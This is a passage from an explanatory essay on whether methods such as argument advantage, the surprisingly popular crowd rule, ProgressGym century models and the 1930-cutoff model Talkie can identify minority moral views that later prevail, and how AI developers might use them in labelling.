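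The researchers used polls up to 2010 to forecast the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018. Their forecast had a root-mean-square error of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for one that extended past trends and 6.7 for one that assumed no change. But people had rated the arguments after 2010, when they could already see which way some of the debates were going, so this was not a pure test of foresight.

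The forecasts for later years are a fairer test because the researchers published their method and predictions before the next survey results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey until 2021 and cut its response rate from 60% to 17%. The forecasts cover 102 opinions up to 2030, but only 60 of them appeared in the survey. Argument advantage predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of these, compared with 60% for past trends. The two methods' errors were equally large, and only slightly smaller than those of a forecast of no change.

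Strimling and colleagues then left out 14 questions related to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. Argument advantage was right about 76% of the remaining questions and past trends about 61%. The researchers had not planned this exclusion, and a developer forecasting opinion cannot know in advance which events to exclude. The researchers argue that such events matter less over longer periods, a claim that the survey waves up to 2030 can test.

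Predicting that the liberal side of every question will win might work almost as well as using argument advantage. Argument advantage is very closely related to which opinions liberals prefer, so the two methods would have made mostly the same predictions. According to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, American opinion on moral issues has moved in a liberal direction with only a few exceptions. The polling results therefore cannot fully separate the effect of arguments from other causes of the same trend. The trend has also weakened lately on same-sex marriage, one of the theory's best examples. In a Swedish policy brief, the Institute for Futures Studies attributes the rapid growth in American support for same-sex marriage to its links with equality and freedom, but that support has since slipped in Gallup's polls.

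### Argument advantage on the historical cases

Opposition to slavery should have had a large argument advantage in 1688. The Germantown petitioners wrote about violence, theft, broken families and liberty of the body, and their opponents could hardly have claimed that freeing a slave harmed him more than selling him. But the arguments on the researchers' list concern what happens to "someone", and a slave owner filling in the survey might not have ticked "someone is denied his or her rights" because he didn't think a slave had any rights to deny. The same difficulty arises with farmed animals today, since two people may agree that a hen suffers in a cage but disagree about whether she is someone.

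The list of accepted kinds of argument comes from studies of modern populations and may not fit other periods. In the fourth century, almost everyone who heard Gregory preach probably accepted appeals to divine authority. A researcher at the time would have had to find out which arguments people on all sides accepted, and that list might have favoured the slave owners.

The result for eugenics could have gone either way. Its supporters in 1900 claimed that sterilisation would prevent suffering, while opponents could have pointed to the violence of forced surgery and the loss of liberty. Nobody measured which of these arguments the public would have ticked. Prohibition also splits the accepted arguments between the two sides, because its supporters could appeal to the harm drunkards did to their families and its opponents to the liberty of moderate drinkers.

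Even a perfect forecast would predict only how popular an opinion will be. If a developer in 1900 had correctly foreseen that about two thirds of Americans would favour compulsory sterilisation in 1937, and had trained a model on that forecast, the model would have spread the mistake sooner. If many people had used the model, its answers might also have helped make the forecast come true.

Argument advantage is more useful for choosing which items to review again. Suppose four of five annotators label a practice acceptable, but the panel as a whole ticks more of the widely accepted arguments against it than for it. The majority label then conflicts with the panel's reasons, so the developer could keep the votes, ask for written explanations and recruit more annotators, without assuming that the minority is right.

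### An answer more popular than people expect

Another method is to ask annotators to predict each other's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) begins with a question that most people get wrong, which is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. The researchers therefore ask everyone to answer the question and to guess what percentage of people will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

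They explain the logic with two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is not the capital but 60% of people say it is, and in the other it is the capital and 90% say so. People know both percentages but are unsure which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and it is correct despite getting only 40% of the vote. Weighting votes by confidence does not solve the problem, because people who gave the wrong answer about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as those who gave the right one.

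The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, with a reduction of 48% on state capitals but 14% on general knowledge. The art results are the closest to the problem of minority views. An art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that most art is cheap, and majority vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

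A minority moral view could win in the same way. John Stuart Mill later recalled general surprise that his 1867 proposal to give women the vote had won as many as 73 votes. If members had predicted that it would get less than the 27% it received, the rule would have selected women's suffrage.

With rarer views, the outcome depends on small differences between guesses. Suppose that in 1958 the 4% of Americans who approved of interracial marriage had guessed that 10% of people did, while everyone else had guessed 2%. The average guess would have been 2.3%, below the actual 4%, so approval would have been surprisingly popular and become the label. If everyone else had guessed 6%, the average would have been 6.2% and disapproval would have won. Prelec and colleagues expect some people to find the prediction too hard and guess an even split. If only one person in ten had done this in the first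 example, the average guess would have risen by nearly five points and disapproval would have won there too.

The rule could also bring out opinions that people hide. If many men in Bentham's England had privately thought that sex between men should be legal, and had been able to say so in an anonymous vote, support would probably have been higher than anyone predicted. But the rule would also bring out hidden prejudice. In 2021, 6% of Americans did not approve of interracial marriage. If people had guessed 4% on average, the rule would have labelled such marriages unacceptable.

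Prelec and colleagues argue that the rule can be used for questions nobody can verify, such as legal and historical disputes. Their proof that it picks the best answer assumes that people know how others would vote in each possible world. People asked about a state capital can draw on what they know about other states and common mistakes. A citizen of Syracuse asked about slavery would have had to know how many people would condemn it if it were wrong, and how many would if it were not. A moral realist may think these numbers differ, because people can notice suffering and reason about it. But the citizen had seen only one society, and a relativist would deny that the two worlds differ at all.

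None of the 490 items was a moral question. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested the rule on sports and elections, and notes that researchers had usually applied it to factual judgments. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that the success of crowds with facts does not extend to moral controversies, where even supposed experts disagree. A developer could still record the predictions cheaply and compare them with opinion decades later to see whether surprisingly popular moral views tend to spread, although this would not show whether those views deserve to.

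### Models of past centuries

Waiting decades for a result is impractical, so some researchers test methods on models of the past. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues made two such models for each century, a smaller and a larger one. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers based on its answers to 5,104 questions. They count two models as similar if their sets of numbers, each treated as a vector, point in nearly the same direction.

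These models stand in for people in three tasks. In the first, an AI system receives preferences from each century in turn and has to match them as they change. In the second, it receives the same information but scores higher if its values resemble those of later centuries. In the third, the century models also learn from the AI system's answers, and the score depends on whether the century models still develop as the later models did.

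The prediction task comes closest to recognising dissent that will last, but its results are not very encouraging. The best score, 31.7, came from retraining the system on each century's preferences without making any predictions. Methods that extended past trends scored between 29.8 and 31.3 with the same training technique. With a different technique, extending trends scored as high as 29.5, compared with 23.3 for retraining. Some other runs failed completely because the training left the models unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models can reflect changes in values only to a limited extent.

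The design would also miss several of the historical cases. Each step is a century long, but compulsory sterilisation and the prohibition of alcohol both became law and lost support within a century. A list of 19 general values could stay almost the same while opinion on one practice, such as slavery, reversed. Since all the century models started from a modern one, a system might appear to predict a change that the models it learned from already contained information about.

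The obvious way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on old text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, published between 1700 and 1913. In their tests, these models predicted descriptions of events after the cutoff less well than descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model showed little difference. Later knowledge can still get in, because libraries add stamps, catalogue entries and notes to the books they scan. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a larger model trained on text up to about 1930, can name the American president of 1936.

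### Talkie's answers, and the ones left out

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie to study how people today see the past. Talking to it made participants less inclined to believe that people were more moral a century ago. For this experiment, the researchers had Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, complete the same twelve sentences with a moral judgment and a reason. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten of them. For example, Talkie's completion described interracial marriage as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

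Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, such as abortion, euthanasia and premarital sex. They drew four of the twelve from a survey after ranking its questions by how far public opinion had moved. Disagreement between the models was therefore likely from the start, and the result of ten out of twelve does not measure how much moral opinion has changed since 1930. A set that included theft and broken promises would presumably have shown more agreement.

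The reported answers also leave out variation within each model. The researchers collected 25 random completions of each sentence from Talkie and selected one as its reference answer, favouring the side that most of them took. This is close to a majority vote among 25 answers from the same model. Talkie's completions about euthanasia and spanking fell on both sides, but the participants had to predict a single answer. Of GPT-5.5's 300 initial completions, 94 took no position, so the researchers made it choose between two.

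Talkie's majority answer also doesn't show what most people thought in 1930. Its training text comes from people who could write, find a publisher and have their work preserved, so it would lack opinions like those in Bentham's unpublished essay. It may also overrepresent campaigners, since a small group can print far more than its share of pamphlets. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie with the earliest available polls on eight of the subjects, which date from 1936 to 1969. The two agreed on five, but coin tosses would match the polls on at least five 36% of the time.

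The completions that the researchers set aside are the interesting ones for anyone studying minority views. If Talkie gave an approving answer about interracial marriage 4% of the time, there would be a 36% chance that none of its 25 completions approved, and almost no chance that the reference answer did. A different experiment could show whether the view that later prevailed was already there:

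1. Historians list moral questions that people disputed before 1930, without regard to what happened next. The list must include causes that failed, such as eugenics and prohibition, as well as questions on which hardly anyone disagreed, such as murder.
2. Researchers collect at least 300 completions per question, which gives a 95% chance of finding an answer that the model produces 1% of the time. They use several wordings, including some that reverse the question, and publish every completion.
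3. People who do not know which model wrote the completions sort them by the side they take and by the reasons they give.
4. The researchers repeat the procedure with models that have earlier cutoffs, and with the modern model of the same design that Talkie's developers released for comparison.

The questions about murder would show how often the model makes mistakes. If 3% of its completions express approval of murder, then 4% approval of interracial marriage is hardly evidence of a minority view. The 4% would be better evidence if those completions included coherent reasons and the model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models with earlier cutoffs would help rule out leaks from later text.

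If the completions included the view that later prevailed, that would show only that old text contained it. To test whether anyone could have recognised it in advance, researchers would need to choose a rule before looking at the outcomes. They could count how often each side's reasons appeal to harm, fairness and liberty, or have the model estimate what share of people would agree and look for answers that are surprisingly popular. They would then check whether the rule favours minority views that later won over those that later lost, and whether it does so better than choosing the most common minority answer. Twelve questions would be too few, especially if several concern the same subject. The test would also need enough failed causes, which are harder to find because fewer historians have written about them.
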